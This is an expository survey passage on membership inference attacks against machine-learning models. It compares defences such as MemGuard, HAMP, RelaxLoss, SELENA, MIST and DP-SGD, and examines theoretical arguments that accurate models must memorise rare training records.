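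Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that labels contain more information than the gap attack uses. Small changes to a record are usually less likely to change the model's label if the model was trained on that record. An attacker can therefore send many slightly altered copies of Anna's record and count how often the label stays correct. Against an undefended Texas100 model, this label-only attack was 80.3% accurate, and an attack that used confidences was 84.0% accurate. MemGuard reduced the confidence attack's accuracy to 50.0% but did not change the label-only attack's accuracy.

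The attack on Texas100 took 10,000 queries per record. For photographs, about 2,500 queries per image matched an attack with full access to the confidences, and cost roughly 25 US cents per image. Limiting queries would not help much, because an attacker can open several accounts. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) also found that altering the confidences does not stop attacks that use only the predicted labels.

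A warning sign from this work is an attack that has access to the model's confidence scores but does worse than the gap attack. In that case, the defence has hidden information from that attack without removing it from the model.

A defence can get below the floor only by narrowing the gap itself. The table shows the floor for several defences on Texas100, calculated from accuracies in Chen and Pattabiraman's comparison. Their undefended model overfitted less than the one in the MemGuard experiments, so its floor is lower.

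| Defence | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy of the gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 54.8% | 61.0% |
| MemGuard | 76.8% | 54.8% | 61.0% |
| HAMP | 68.6% | 54.4% | 57.1% |
| Adversarial regularisation | 62.8% | 51.6% | 55.6% |
| SELENA | 58.6% | 53.6% | 52.5% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 4 | 43.1% | 39.5% | 51.8% |

HAMP's lower floor comes entirely from its training, because randomizing the confidence scores doesn't change the predicted labels. SELENA brings the gap attack's accuracy almost as close to random guessing as DP-SGD does, but its model loses only about one point of accuracy, compared with 15 for DP-SGD. On this evidence, changing how a model is trained looks much more promising than changing its output.

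A small gap does not guarantee privacy, however. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained networks on 2,500 CIFAR-10 photographs, with and without shifted copies of each one. Adding the shifted copies raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and narrowed the gap. But an attacker who queried the resulting model with the same shifts did better than the confidence attack did against the network trained without them, because the model had learned the shifted copies too.

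### Defences that change the training

Adversarial regularisation, which Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr proposed in 2018, trains the model and a membership attacker against each other. The attacker learns to spot training records, and the model learns to classify well while making the attacker less accurate. On Purchase100 the method lowered test accuracy from 80.9% to 76.6%, and Nasr and colleagues reported an attack accuracy of 51.6%. Song and Mittal raised the attack accuracy to 59.5% by comparing simple statistics of the model's output with a separate threshold for each class. Their best attack reached 59.2% against a model that was trained normally but stopped early, at almost the same test accuracy. Adversarial regularisation gave no more protection than early stopping because the model had learned to defend against one particular attacker.

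Most attacks depend on training records having a very low loss, so *RelaxLoss* (Chen, Yu and Fritz, 2022) keeps the average loss from falling far below a chosen level, rather than training against any particular attack. While a batch's loss is above that level, training proceeds as usual. When the loss drops below it, the algorithm applies one of two corrections, alternating between them on successive passes through the data. One changes the model's weights to raise the loss. The other keeps the model's confidence in the right class and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the rest, so that no single wrong class overtakes the right one.

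Across seven combinations of dataset and network, RelaxLoss raised the models' accuracy by up to 3.3 points and never lowered it. Standard attacks were at most 50.7% accurate. Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who trained shadow models with RelaxLoss. These attackers did better every time, with accuracies from 53.8% to 84.2%. The 84.2% came from a network trained on CIFAR-100 photographs, where the standard attack had scored exactly 50%. The paper describes RelaxLoss as the first defence to withstand a wide range of attacks without losing utility, but in its own results the protection depended heavily on what the attacker knew.

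SELENA is designed to make a model behave the same way on its training records as on new ones. Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture*, train 25 sub-models on overlapping parts of the data. For each training record, SELENA averages the predictions of ten sub-models that were not trained on it, then trains a final model to reproduce these averages. Since none of the ten sub-models was trained on Anna's record, their average prediction for her should be the kind any new patient would get.

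The accuracy of the final models ranged from 3.9 points below the undefended model to 0.3 points above it. The best attack was between 54.3% and 58.3% accurate, compared with 66.0% to 74.8% without a defence. Tang and colleagues included an adaptive attacker who knew half the training set and built a copy of the whole system to estimate the averages. Training on CIFAR-100 with one graphics processor took 29.6 hours instead of 1.8, but the finished model makes predictions at normal speed. MemGuard adds its computation at prediction time instead, taking over 11 minutes to process 1,000 Texas100 queries that SELENA processed in 0.7 seconds.

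*MIST* (Li, Li and Ribeiro, 2023) builds on the observation that most records need little protection, because the model would predict them well without training on them. In each round, the algorithm divides the data into a few parts, usually two to four, and trains a copy of the model on each. It then adjusts each copy to bring its confidence on its own records closer to the average confidence of the other copies, which did not train on those records in that round. The adjustment changes almost nothing for typical records, because the copies already have similar confidence on them, but for unusual records, where their confidence differs, it undoes part of what the copy memorised. Finally, the algorithm averages the copies' parameters and starts the next round with a new division of the data.

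Li and colleagues tuned MIST to lose less than one point of accuracy and attacked it with LiRA and a stronger variant, using reference models with the same defence. At 0.1% false positives, the best attack's true positive rate fell from about 12.8% to 1.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 36.9% to 3.0% on CIFAR-100. These are strong results against capable attackers, but the rates are averages over the whole dataset, and MIST's stated purpose is to protect the most exposed records. Li and colleagues also compared the defences on the 1,000 images that LiRA could recognise most easily. That is a better test, but the ranking of undefended CIFAR-10 images showed that even the 500 most exposed images can be much safer on average than the worst one.

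### Five defences retested on the most exposed records

Aerni and colleagues rebuilt HAMP, RelaxLoss, SELENA and two methods that learn without directly using the private images or labels, and tested them on CIFAR-10. They required at least 88% test accuracy. Where a defence had privacy settings, they chose the most protective ones that met this requirement.

They trained 64 networks for each defence. Every network trained on the same 49,500 ordinary images and a random half of 500 canaries, which stand in for the most exposed records. Each network then served as the target once, with the other 63 as the attacker's reference models. This gave 32,000 guesses, half about canaries the target had not seen, so a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponded to 16 false positives. A test on a single network would have had only about 250 unseen canaries, too few to measure a rate that low.

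The researchers chose the attack and the canaries to suit each defence. For RelaxLoss, ordinary LiRA and images with random wrong labels were enough. If the model was trained on a picture of a cat labelled "truck", it tends to predict "truck" for that picture, and otherwise it predicts "cat".

HAMP's random confidence scores made LiRA look weak, so Aerni and colleagues built an attack that used only predicted labels. They queried the target with 18 shifted or mirrored versions of each image, recorded which ones it classified correctly, and used the reference models to learn which patterns indicated membership. *OSLO* (2024) notes that earlier label-only attacks struggle at low false positive rates. Li and colleagues found that one such attack on an undefended CIFAR-100 network had an AUC of 0.826 but did no better than guessing at a 0.1% false positive rate. Against HAMP, the new attack found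 28.5% of the mislabelled canaries at the same false positive rate. LiRA found more than twice as many when the researchers switched off HAMP's random scores, so the scores did hide some information. A better label-only attack might close part of that difference.

Testing SELENA required a different kind of canary. Tang and colleagues proved that the averaged sub-models reveal nothing about a record to an attacker who queries them with that record. The proof does not cover what an attacker can learn about it by querying with a different record. Suppose the hospital holds two nearly identical records of Anna's, one of them with the wrong diagnosis. To set the training target for the correct record, SELENA averages the predictions of sub-models that were not trained on it. Some of them were trained on the wrong record and predict its diagnosis. The final model learns the error, and an attacker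 can infer that the wrong record was in the data.

Tang and colleagues had thought such cases were unlikely, but Aerni and colleagues found similar pairs in CIFAR-10, including a bird that closely resembles another bird labelled "airplane". With mislabelled images alone, the attack on SELENA had a true positive rate of 13.8%. The rate rose to 52.7% when each mislabelled image also had a correctly labelled copy that was in the training data half the time. It was 99.7% in a harsher test where mislabelled copies were always present.

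One of the two remaining methods was self-supervised learning, which Aerni and colleagues tested in two versions, SimCLR and MoCo. A network first learns, without labels, to represent altered versions of the same image in similar ways, and a simple classifier is then trained on those representations. Because the first stage doesn't use labels, mislabelled images would not work as canaries there, so Aerni and colleagues used 500 images from a different collection, ImageNet. The attacker measured how similarly the network represented two altered versions of an image, which required access to the network's internal representations.

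The other was data-free distillation, in which a model trained on the private images teaches a second model using only synthetic images. The table gives true positive rates at 0.1% false positives. The typical-image column uses standard LiRA, and the canary column uses the attack suited to each defence.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Typical images | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
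| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

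Aerni and colleagues estimate that testing on canaries instead of typical images raises measured leakage by a factor of between two and more than fifty. In the table, the empirical defences leak between 7 and 55 times as much on canaries as on typical images, though for some defences the attack also changes. Data-free distillation looked like the safest of the five on typical images but was the second worst on canaries.

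None of the defences matched the accuracy of the undefended network. RelaxLoss had improved accuracy in its designers' tests, but the undefended CIFAR-10 networks in those tests were trained on 12,000 images and were only 70.5% or 73.8% accurate. In the tests by Aerni and colleagues, RelaxLoss was more than five points less accurate than a well-trained network. Part of that gap was deliberate, because they accepted lower accuracy in exchange for protection and, following the original design, did not train on altered images. Still, a defence that also works as a regulariser will compare most favourably with a model that needed regularisation.

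### DP-SGD without a meaningful guarantee

The last three rows of the table come from DP-SGD tuned for accuracy, which is unusual. Designers of empirical defences normally compare their work with DP-SGD at an ε of about 4 to 8, where it is far less accurate, and often use the original 2016 algorithm. None of the earlier evaluations of these five defences included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues argued that this comparison is unfair, because a defence with no guarantee should be compared with a version of DP-SGD that also gives up its guarantee for accuracy. They used much less noise and added recent improvements, such as averaging each image's gradient over several altered versions before clipping it.

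The resulting ε was above 3,000 for the medium version and above 100 million for the high-accuracy one, too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. Yet the high-accuracy version leaked at least 5.5 times less on canaries than the empirical defences of similar accuracy. The medium version was slightly more accurate than HAMP, the most protective of the other defences, and leaked about a tenth as much.

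One likely reason is that clipping limits how far any single record can move the model at each step, even with little noise. The formal analysis also assumes an attacker who sees every update, whereas these attackers saw only the final model. But at these settings DP-SGD is an empirical defence too. Its low figures come from tests with LiRA and three kinds of canary, and a better attack could raise them, as better attacks raised the figures for the other defences.

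The comparison is also limited because it covers a single dataset of small photographs, and because SELENA and data-free distillation were both slightly more accurate than the high-accuracy DP-SGD model. When the researchers raised DP-SGD's accuracy to 91.8%, its leakage jumped to 63.2%, which left SELENA both more accurate and better protected. Neither would be acceptable for medical records, but the result shows that DP-SGD does not protect best at every level of accuracy.

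The case against SELENA also depends heavily on near-duplicates. With isolated mislabelled images, its rate was 13.8%, not far above DP-SGD's 9.5%, and SELENA was almost two percentage points more accurate. The higher rate with near-duplicates matters only for some datasets. Hospitals, for example, often have several scans or blood tests from the same patient, and some will carry a coding error, so near-duplicates with conflicting labels are a realistic concern.

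Aerni and colleagues checked whether the canaries represent real records, but only for undefended networks. For defended networks this is an assumption, and the canaries could be more exposed than any real image. A developer who is sure that the data contain no mislabelled or strange records could reasonably discount these figures, but few developers can be sure of that.

MIST was not among the five. Li and colleagues had compared it with DP-SGD at similar accuracy and found that MIST leaked less over the whole dataset. But they used the original DP-SGD algorithm, and their separate test on exposed records used the 1,000 images that LiRA recognised most easily rather than canaries. The two studies therefore don't show whether MIST or the improved DP-SGD would protect canaries better.

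### Synthetic data and "privacy for free"

Data-free distillation trains a second model on synthetic images and the first model's outputs, so the second model never sees a private image or label. An attacker could still use the second model to identify 72.2% of the mislabelled canaries. Some researchers had argued that the method protects people because the synthetic images look nothing like the private ones, but this result shows that it is risky to judge privacy by appearance.

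The same intuition lay behind a public dispute about dataset condensation, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one, so that a model trained on the small set performs nearly as well as possible for its size. In *Privacy for Free*, Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) argued that condensation also protects the people in the original data, using a theoretical analysis and tests against existing membership attacks. The paper won an award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

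Carlini, Feldman and Nasr replied the same year in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*. They found major flaws in the original paper's theory and experiments, and concluded that it gave no statistically significant evidence that condensation protects better than a naive baseline. They added that published DP-SGD results already offered higher accuracy and a provably lower success rate for membership attacks. Aerni and colleagues later left condensation out of their tests because they judged that earlier work had already circumvented it.

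The reply leaves open the possibility that synthetic data can sometimes help. A very small synthetic set cannot carry every detail of a large dataset, so it probably leaks less about most people than the full data would. But training on it can also greatly reduce accuracy, and the few details that survive may belong to unusual people. Training on synthetic data has a privacy guarantee only if the process that creates the data has one.

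### Evidence for a claim of no loss

HAMP is the most instructive case because Chen and Pattabiraman avoided most of the earlier mistakes. They used strong attacks, including label-only ones, gave the attacker defended reference models, and reported attack performance at low false positive rates. But they did not separate the most exposed records from the rest. A credible claim needs that step, with canaries chosen for the particular defence. It also needs evidence that the same canaries leak heavily from an undefended model, since otherwise low measured leakage may only mean that the canaries were badly chosen.

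The attacker in such a test should know the whole defence and should try attacks that use only predicted labels as well as attacks that use confidence scores. If the defence releases the model file or an intermediate representation, the attacker should have that too. A designer who cannot break the defence should at least show that each attack beats the gap attack, or explain why it does not.

The accuracy comparison has to start from the best ordinary model that the same data and computing budget allow. The protected model should then pass a non-inferiority test against that model, for its confidences and for small groups as well as for its top labels. The comparison should also include early stopping and DP-SGD, both tuned to match the new defence's accuracy. If either leaks less than the new defence, the new defence has no privacy advantage, even if it leaks much less than an undefended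 model.

Such tests take so much computation that a slow defence may look good only because it has not faced the attack that would break it. SELENA trains 26 models to produce one, so an attack with 100 reference models requires training 2,600 models. Li and colleagues had enough computing power to do this for only some of their datasets and networks. They never ran their strongest attack against MemGuard, because MemGuard has to calculate new noise for every altered query.

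Newer claims of protection without loss of accuracy need the same scrutiny. FISGuard's reported success is against an attack on training gradients, which is a separate threat from an attacker who can only query the finished model. TIER's "Pareto-dominant profile" is relative to particular rivals on particular measures. RelaxLoss and SELENA also outperformed their rivals when they were published, but both did worse than DP-SGD once tests focused on the most exposed records.

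## Whether accurate models must memorise rare examples

The defences in the last section kept most of a model's accuracy but left its most exposed records easy to identify. Better methods might fix this, or high accuracy might require some exposure. Feldman (2019) gave the strongest argument that it does in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, which argues that a model can often predict rare cases well only by memorising the few examples of them in its training data.

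### The long-tail argument

Feldman treats each class, such as photographs of birds or patients with one type of leukaemia, as a mixture of subgroups. A few subgroups are common, and the many rare ones form the "long tail" of the data.

1. Rare subgroups together make up a large share of all cases.
2. Some of them appear exactly once in the training data.
3. From one record, a learning algorithm cannot tell whether its subgroup is common enough to matter or so rare that it will never come up again.
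4. The most accurate algorithm therefore fits every such record, including the useless ones.
5. A model that gets a record right only because it trained on it behaves differently on that record, so an attacker can detect it.

Suppose the hospital now has 10,000 training records, and 1,000 of them are each the only record from a subgroup that makes up 1 in 10,000 patients. Together these subgroups account for 10% of future patients. A model that ignores the 1,000 records can be up to 10 percentage points less accurate than one that learns from them. If it guesses among the three types of leukaemia for these patients and is right a third of the time, it loses about 6.7 points.

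Most of the argument depends on step 3. Feldman describes a population in which half of all cases come from subgroups with a frequency of 1/n, where n is the number of training records, and half from subgroups with a frequency of 1/n². For the hospital, that means 5,000 subgroups that each cover 1 in 10,000 patients and 50 million that each cover 1 in 100 million. About 1,840 of the more common subgroups and 5,000 of the very rare ones would appear exactly once in the training data. Fitting the 1,840 records from the more common subgroups helps with 18% of future patients, while fitting the other 5,000 helps almost nobody. An algorithm given the true frequencies could avoid fitting those 5,000 records with almost no loss of accuracy. Without the frequencies, it has to fit all 6,840 or lose accuracy.

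Feldman's main theorem puts a price on each lone record that an algorithm A gets wrong:

$$\text{error}(A)\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb E\big[\text{lone records that }A\text{ gets wrong}\big],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E\,[f^2(1-f)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb E\,[f(1-f)^{n-1}]}.$$

Here f is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once. In the example with 1,000 lone records, τ₁ is 1/10,000. Feldman also calculated τ₁ for a Zipf distribution, a standard model of long tails in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 records, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the records are lone records. If there are ten classes, the lowest possible error rate is about 15%, and an algorithm that does not fit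 the lone records well has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

The theorem assumes that the algorithm cannot infer a lone record's label from the other records. If it can, for example because pretraining on public data covered the subgroup, the model can predict the label correctly without memorising it. The theorem allows for some wrong labels. Fitting a recorded label is still the best strategy as long as that label is more likely to be true than any other, so the most accurate model memorises some errors too.

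This supports the frontier claim for models close to the lowest possible error. An ordinary model may have much higher error, so this does not establish the blanket claim.

### The memorisation score

To say precisely what "memorise" means, Feldman compares models trained with and without a record. For record i in training set S, with features xᵢ and label yᵢ, the memorisation score is

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr_{h\,\text{trained on}\,S}[h(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{h\,\text{trained on}\,S\setminus i}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

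The probabilities are over the random choices made in training. Suppose Anna is the only member of her subgroup. Every model trained with her record gets her diagnosis right, and a third of the models trained without it do so by luck. Her score is the difference, 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A typical patient's score is close to zero, because a model trained without that patient's record would still get the diagnosis right. Averaged over records and datasets, the score is almost exactly the generalisation gap.

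Differential privacy limits the score directly. Let p_in and p_out be the two probabilities for Anna. Under ε-differential privacy, removing her record can multiply the chance of a wrong diagnosis by at most e^ε, so 1 − p_out ≤ e^ε(1 − p_in). Rearranging gives

$$p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}}\;\le\;(1-e^{-\varepsilon})(1-p_{\text{out}})\;\le\;1-e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024) prove the cap of 1 − e^(−ε) in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*. The definition also requires p_in ≤ e^ε p_out, and both limits apply to the model's predictions for Anna and for a new patient from her subgroup. The table applies these limits to the 1,000 lone records, ignoring δ and assuming that a model trained without the relevant record is right a third of the time.

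| ε | Highest possible memorisation score | Highest possible accuracy on the 1,000 subgroups | Smallest possible loss in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 36.8% | 6.3 points |
| 1 | 0.63 | 75.5% | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 0.86 | 91.0% | 0.9 points |
| 4 | 0.98 | 98.8% | 0.1 points |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 99.98% | 0.002 points |

If the premises hold, this hospital must give up several points of accuracy to get strong privacy, whatever algorithm it uses. At ε = 8, however, the long-tail argument requires almost no loss, so it cannot by itself explain why DP-SGD so often loses many points at similar settings.

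### How long the tail is in real data

Feldman cites evidence of long tails in SUN, a benchmark for recognising objects in scenes. A few object classes have many examples and most have few. Within a class such as buses or people, some combinations of visible and hidden parts are also common and many others are rare.

However, the argument needs many subgroups with a frequency near 1/n, not just a long tail. Feldman proves that if almost no subgroups fall in that range, ignoring the lone records barely reduces accuracy, however many there are. If the hospital's 1,000 lone patients all came from subgroups that each make up 1 in 100 million patients, ignoring them would lower accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points.

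Researchers cannot directly count the subgroups with frequencies near 1/n, because the ones that matter depend on how the model represents the data and may not match any category people would recognise. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang instead tested the theory's predictions in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They estimated memorisation scores for images in standard collections, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by training thousands of networks. According to Feldman's summary, the memorised images were a mix of outliers, mislabelled images and correctly labelled but unusual ones. Removing them from the training data significantly lowered accuracy on new images.

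They also found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training data and one in the test data. When the training image was left out of training, the network became much worse at recognising its partner but hardly changed on the other test images. This is good evidence that memorising a single example can help with a new case. It shows that the networks people use benefit from memorisation, but a different method might do as well without it.

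Arpit and colleagues suggested in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) that learning does not need memorisation. They found that some kinds of regularisation made networks much worse at fitting random labels without greatly reducing their accuracy on real ones. Feldman replies that when trained on the real labels, nearly all of these networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly but got at most 78% of new images right, so they must have memorised many real labels. Only two techniques prevented this near-perfect fit, and with either one, networks that were worse at fitting random labels were also less accurate on new images.

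### What changes as the dataset grows

As a dataset grows, a smaller share of its records are the only example of their subgroup. If there are 10,000 equally common subgroups, a dataset of 10,000 records contains about 3,680 of these lone records on average. With 50,000 records there are about 340, and with 100,000 about five. The share falls more slowly in real long-tailed data, but for any fixed population it eventually approaches zero.

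Feldman calculated how much accuracy is lost by limiting every memorisation score to 0.5 in a problem with ten classes and a Zipf distribution of subgroups. The same loss applies to differential privacy at ε ≈ 1.8, even if it protects only the labels.

| Subgroups | Training records | Lowest possible error | Extra error from limiting memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
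| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

With five times as much data, the error added by the limit fell by more than half. But the lowest possible error fell even faster, so the limit now nearly doubled the error rate instead of raising it by a third. A hospital would therefore see the limit's effect shrink if it measured the added error in percentage points, but grow if it measured the ratio of the error rates.

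The same calculation helps explain why differential privacy can harm small groups more. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 records from one population and 10,000 from another, each with its own 5,000 subgroups. Under the limit, the larger population loses 1.5 points and the smaller one 3.5. The last row shows that a group with more varied cases also loses more than a less varied group of the same size.

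### What a realistic attacker can detect

Step 5 of the argument is weaker than it looks. The gap attack guesses "member" whenever the model predicts the right label. If everyone else's records stay fixed, the attack's advantage against Anna equals her memorisation score. With a score of 0.67, the attacker always detects her when she is in the data, but also guesses "member" in a third of the cases when she is not. With 100 equally likely diagnoses, the false positive rate would be only 1%, so Anna would be easier to identify.

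This attacker also has to know that nobody else in the training data belongs to Anna's subgroup, which a more realistic attacker would not know. If the subgroup makes up 1 in 10,000 patients, there is a 63% chance that the other 9,999 records include at least one of its members, from whose record the model would learn the right diagnosis. This possibility raises the false positive rate from a third to about 75%. For a patient whom nobody else resembles, the rate stays at a third. The records that improve accuracy most can therefore be less exposed to this attack than those that do not improve it.

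An attacker can do better by using confidence scores and training reference models, as LiRA does. Patients with rare findings were among the most exposed in the audit by Knolle and colleagues. But the long-tail theorem concerns only predicted labels, so it does not prove that every accurate model must leak this much.

A developer might try to hide the memorisation by changing the model's answers on the exact training records. Feldman notes that this would barely affect accuracy on complex data, because a new case almost never matches a training record exactly. But it would not provide much protection, because an attacker could query a slightly altered version of Anna's record and see the answer the model gives to everyone in her subgroup.

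That answer may show only that the training data contained someone like Anna. The model can expose Anna herself only if it contains some details that distinguish her from other people in the subgroup.

### Memorising irrelevant details

In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) show that an accurate model sometimes has to contain irrelevant details of its training data. One of their tasks is roughly like naming the subtype of a new patient's disease from a record of 1,000 yes-or-no features. Each rare subtype fixes the values of 100 features, and the other 900 vary at random.

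If the training data contain one patient with a subtype, the algorithm cannot tell the 100 informative features from the 900 accidental ones. An obvious solution is to store the whole record and match each new patient to the closest stored one. Brown and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. Let X be the training data, M the model and P a complete description of the population. For n records of d bits each, every algorithm with close to the lowest possible error satisfies

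$$I(X;M\mid P)=\Omega(nd).$$

The left side is the information the model reveals about its training records to someone who already knows everything about the population. The right side is at least a constant fraction of the bits in the dataset. For another task, predicting the next symbol in a sequence, they proved that the model must contain almost everything about a large subset of its training records.

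The model has to store Anna's irrelevant details only because the algorithm has too little data to tell that they are irrelevant, not because the task is difficult. For some of these tasks, an algorithm that knew the population could produce an equally good model that was exponentially smaller in d.

The theorem does not show that an attacker can extract the information in a reasonable time. Brown and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers and neural networks on artificial data from the subtype task. Their attacker could only query the models, and searched for inputs that the models assigned to each subtype with high confidence. On average, the search recovered more than 97% of the bits in the lone records, so memorisation in this setting led to near-complete reconstruction as well as membership inference.

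The proof also assumes that the subgroups are independent, so data from one does not help the algorithm find the informative features of another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for real language and images, though they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. The assumption often fails in medicine, because a blood count that matters for one type of leukaemia probably matters for others. The theorem therefore supports a strong form of the frontier claim only for tasks with many lone records and little structure shared between subgroups.

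A second patient with the same subtype makes the task much easier. The two patients differ on about half of the 900 accidental features, so the algorithm can rule those out, leaving about 450. A third patient reduces that to about 225. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out how quickly the necessary memorisation falls as examples are added. They studied the simpler problem of deciding whether a new case belongs to a given subgroup, where n is now the number of examples from that subgroup.

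| How members of a subgroup resemble one another | Necessary memorisation, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| They share exact values on a few features, and the rest are random | d/2²ⁿ, for n up to about log d |
| Every yes-or-no feature leans slightly towards a typical value | d/n for n up to about √d, and almost none once n exceeds about √d log d |
| Every numerical feature is shifted slightly, with Gaussian noise | At least d/n, and achievable for n up to about √d |

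In the first row, each extra example cuts the necessary memorisation to about a quarter. Each example roughly doubles the share of informative features among the remaining candidates, and the number of features the model must store is inversely proportional to the square of that share.

In the other two rows, ten examples reduce the necessary memorisation to about a tenth. The lower bound holds because patients in the same subgroup resemble each other only weakly, so most of what a model stores about the training patients is useless for recognising a new one. To retain one useful bit, the model must store about d/n bits about the training data. The researchers also give a simple algorithm that comes close to this limit. It averages the n records, which reduces the noise, and then keeps only about d/n of the features.

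If a record has d = 10,000 yes-or-no features, √d log d is about 900. With somewhat more than 900 examples of a subgroup, a model can classify its members accurately while containing almost no information about any individual record. In a mixture of subgroups, the fewer examples a subgroup has, the more it adds to the total memorisation required. The theorem supports the frontier claim where examples are scarce, but it shows that the necessary memorisation can almost disappear where they are plentiful.

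### Limits that do not depend on rare subgroups

An accurate result can also expose ordinary records. Suppose a hospital publishes only the average of 100 patients' records, each with 10,000 features that are +1 or −1 at random. An attacker multiplies each feature in Anna's record by the corresponding average and adds up the results. If she was not in the data, the sum is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 10. If she was, it is around 100. Each feature reveals little by itself, but together they reveal almost with certainty whether she was in the data, even though nothing about her is unusual.

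In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024), Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues use a more sophisticated version of this idea, called fingerprinting. In stochastic convex optimisation, an algorithm uses a sample of records to choose parameters that minimise the average loss over the whole population. The loss is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

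In the general version, getting within α of the lowest possible loss takes on the order of 1/α² records. In one constructed problem, every algorithm this accurate has some population on which an attacker can confidently identify on the order of 1/α² training records, while rarely mistaking other records for training records. On that population, an algorithm that uses no more data than it needs therefore exposes a constant fraction of its training set. At α = 0.01, the number of records needed and the number identified are both on the order of 10,000. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least at a set rate, both are on the order of 1/α.

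This is closer to a real privacy attack than a count of bits, because the attacker identifies particular records. It supports the frontier claim even for data without a long tail. But the population is a worst case chosen for each algorithm, so the result does not establish how much leakage is necessary for an ordinary hospital dataset. The guaranteed number of exposed records depends on the accuracy, not the size of the dataset, so an algorithm with 100 times more data than it needs might expose only about a hundredth as large a share. *On Traceability in $\ell_p$ Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) extends this work to problems that measure distance in other ways, such as by adding up absolute differences.

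Another theorem shows that differential privacy can make it impossible to learn even a very simple rule, such as a threshold. A threshold rule labels a number positive if it is at or above some cutoff, as when a blood count above a certain level indicates a disease. Without the privacy requirement, an algorithm can place the cutoff anywhere between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. The number of examples it needs for a given accuracy does not depend on how many different values the numbers can take.

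Alon, Livni, Malliaris and Moran proved in *Private PAC Learning Implies Finite Littlestone Dimension* (2019) that differential privacy must sometimes cost accuracy. If there are infinitely many possible values, no fixed number of examples is enough for a differentially private algorithm to learn every threshold rule under every distribution of those values.

The theorem proves that private learning is strictly harder in the worst case, which supports the frontier claim, but it has little practical effect. The impossible case does not arise on a computer that stores blood counts with finite precision. For a finite set of values, the lower bound grows with the number of times one has to take the logarithm of the set's size before the result falls to 1 or below, which is at most five times for values that fit in 64 bits.

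### DP-SGD on unusual images

The lower bounds do not show how much of the practical loss comes from privacy itself and how much from DP-SGD. Ravikumar and colleagues compared memorisation in DP-SGD networks with the cap of 1 − e^(−ε). They took the 500 CIFAR-100 images that ordinary networks memorise most and trained private networks on a random half of them plus the rest of the training set, with 40 networks at each of six values of ε from 1 to 50.

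The average memorisation score of the 500 images rose with ε but stayed well below the cap. At ε = 10 the cap is 0.99995, which allows almost complete memorisation, so DP-SGD prevented much more memorisation than the guarantee required. Some of the difference may be because the networks learned less overall, since an image gets a low score if a network cannot recognise it even after training on it.

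*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses how DP-SGD does this in a small two-layer network. In the paper's model, one part of each image contains a clear signal of its class, and the other contains noise whose pattern differs somewhat between classes. The network can classify an image using the signal or using noise patterns memorised from its training images. The long tail consists of images whose noise closely matches what an ordinary network has memorised.

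Clipping shrinks the updates through which the network memorises noise patterns, and the added privacy noise disrupts what remains of those updates. Zhang and colleagues derived upper bounds on the network's error for all images and for long-tailed images, and found that privacy noise typically raises the bound for long-tailed images faster. A higher upper bound does not prove a higher error, so this part of the argument depends on the experiments.

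The first experiment compared networks trained with and without DP-SGD (ε = 8) on 500 artificial images from five classes. Without DP-SGD, networks did well even when the signal was almost absent, as long as the noise patterns were distinctive enough. With DP-SGD, accuracy was nearly optimal when the signal was strong but fell sharply when it was weak, however distinctive the noise patterns were. Measurements during training showed that the ordinary network learned the signal and the noise patterns to a similar degree, while the private one learned far less of the noise, which suggests why its accuracy fell when the signal was weak.

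The researchers could not separate signal from noise in real images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they ranked test images by how much each added to the variation within its class. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on the most and least unusual images, but private networks were much less accurate on the most unusual ones.

This ranking picks out images that look statistically unusual, which may not be the same as images from subgroups with a single training example. The experiments also used only one value of ε and one set of training settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the difference. The experiments still support the practical claim, because DP-SGD as commonly used loses the most accuracy where memorisation helps most. But differential privacy permits almost complete memorisation of a single record at ε = 8, so a better private algorithm could in principle recover much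 of this loss.

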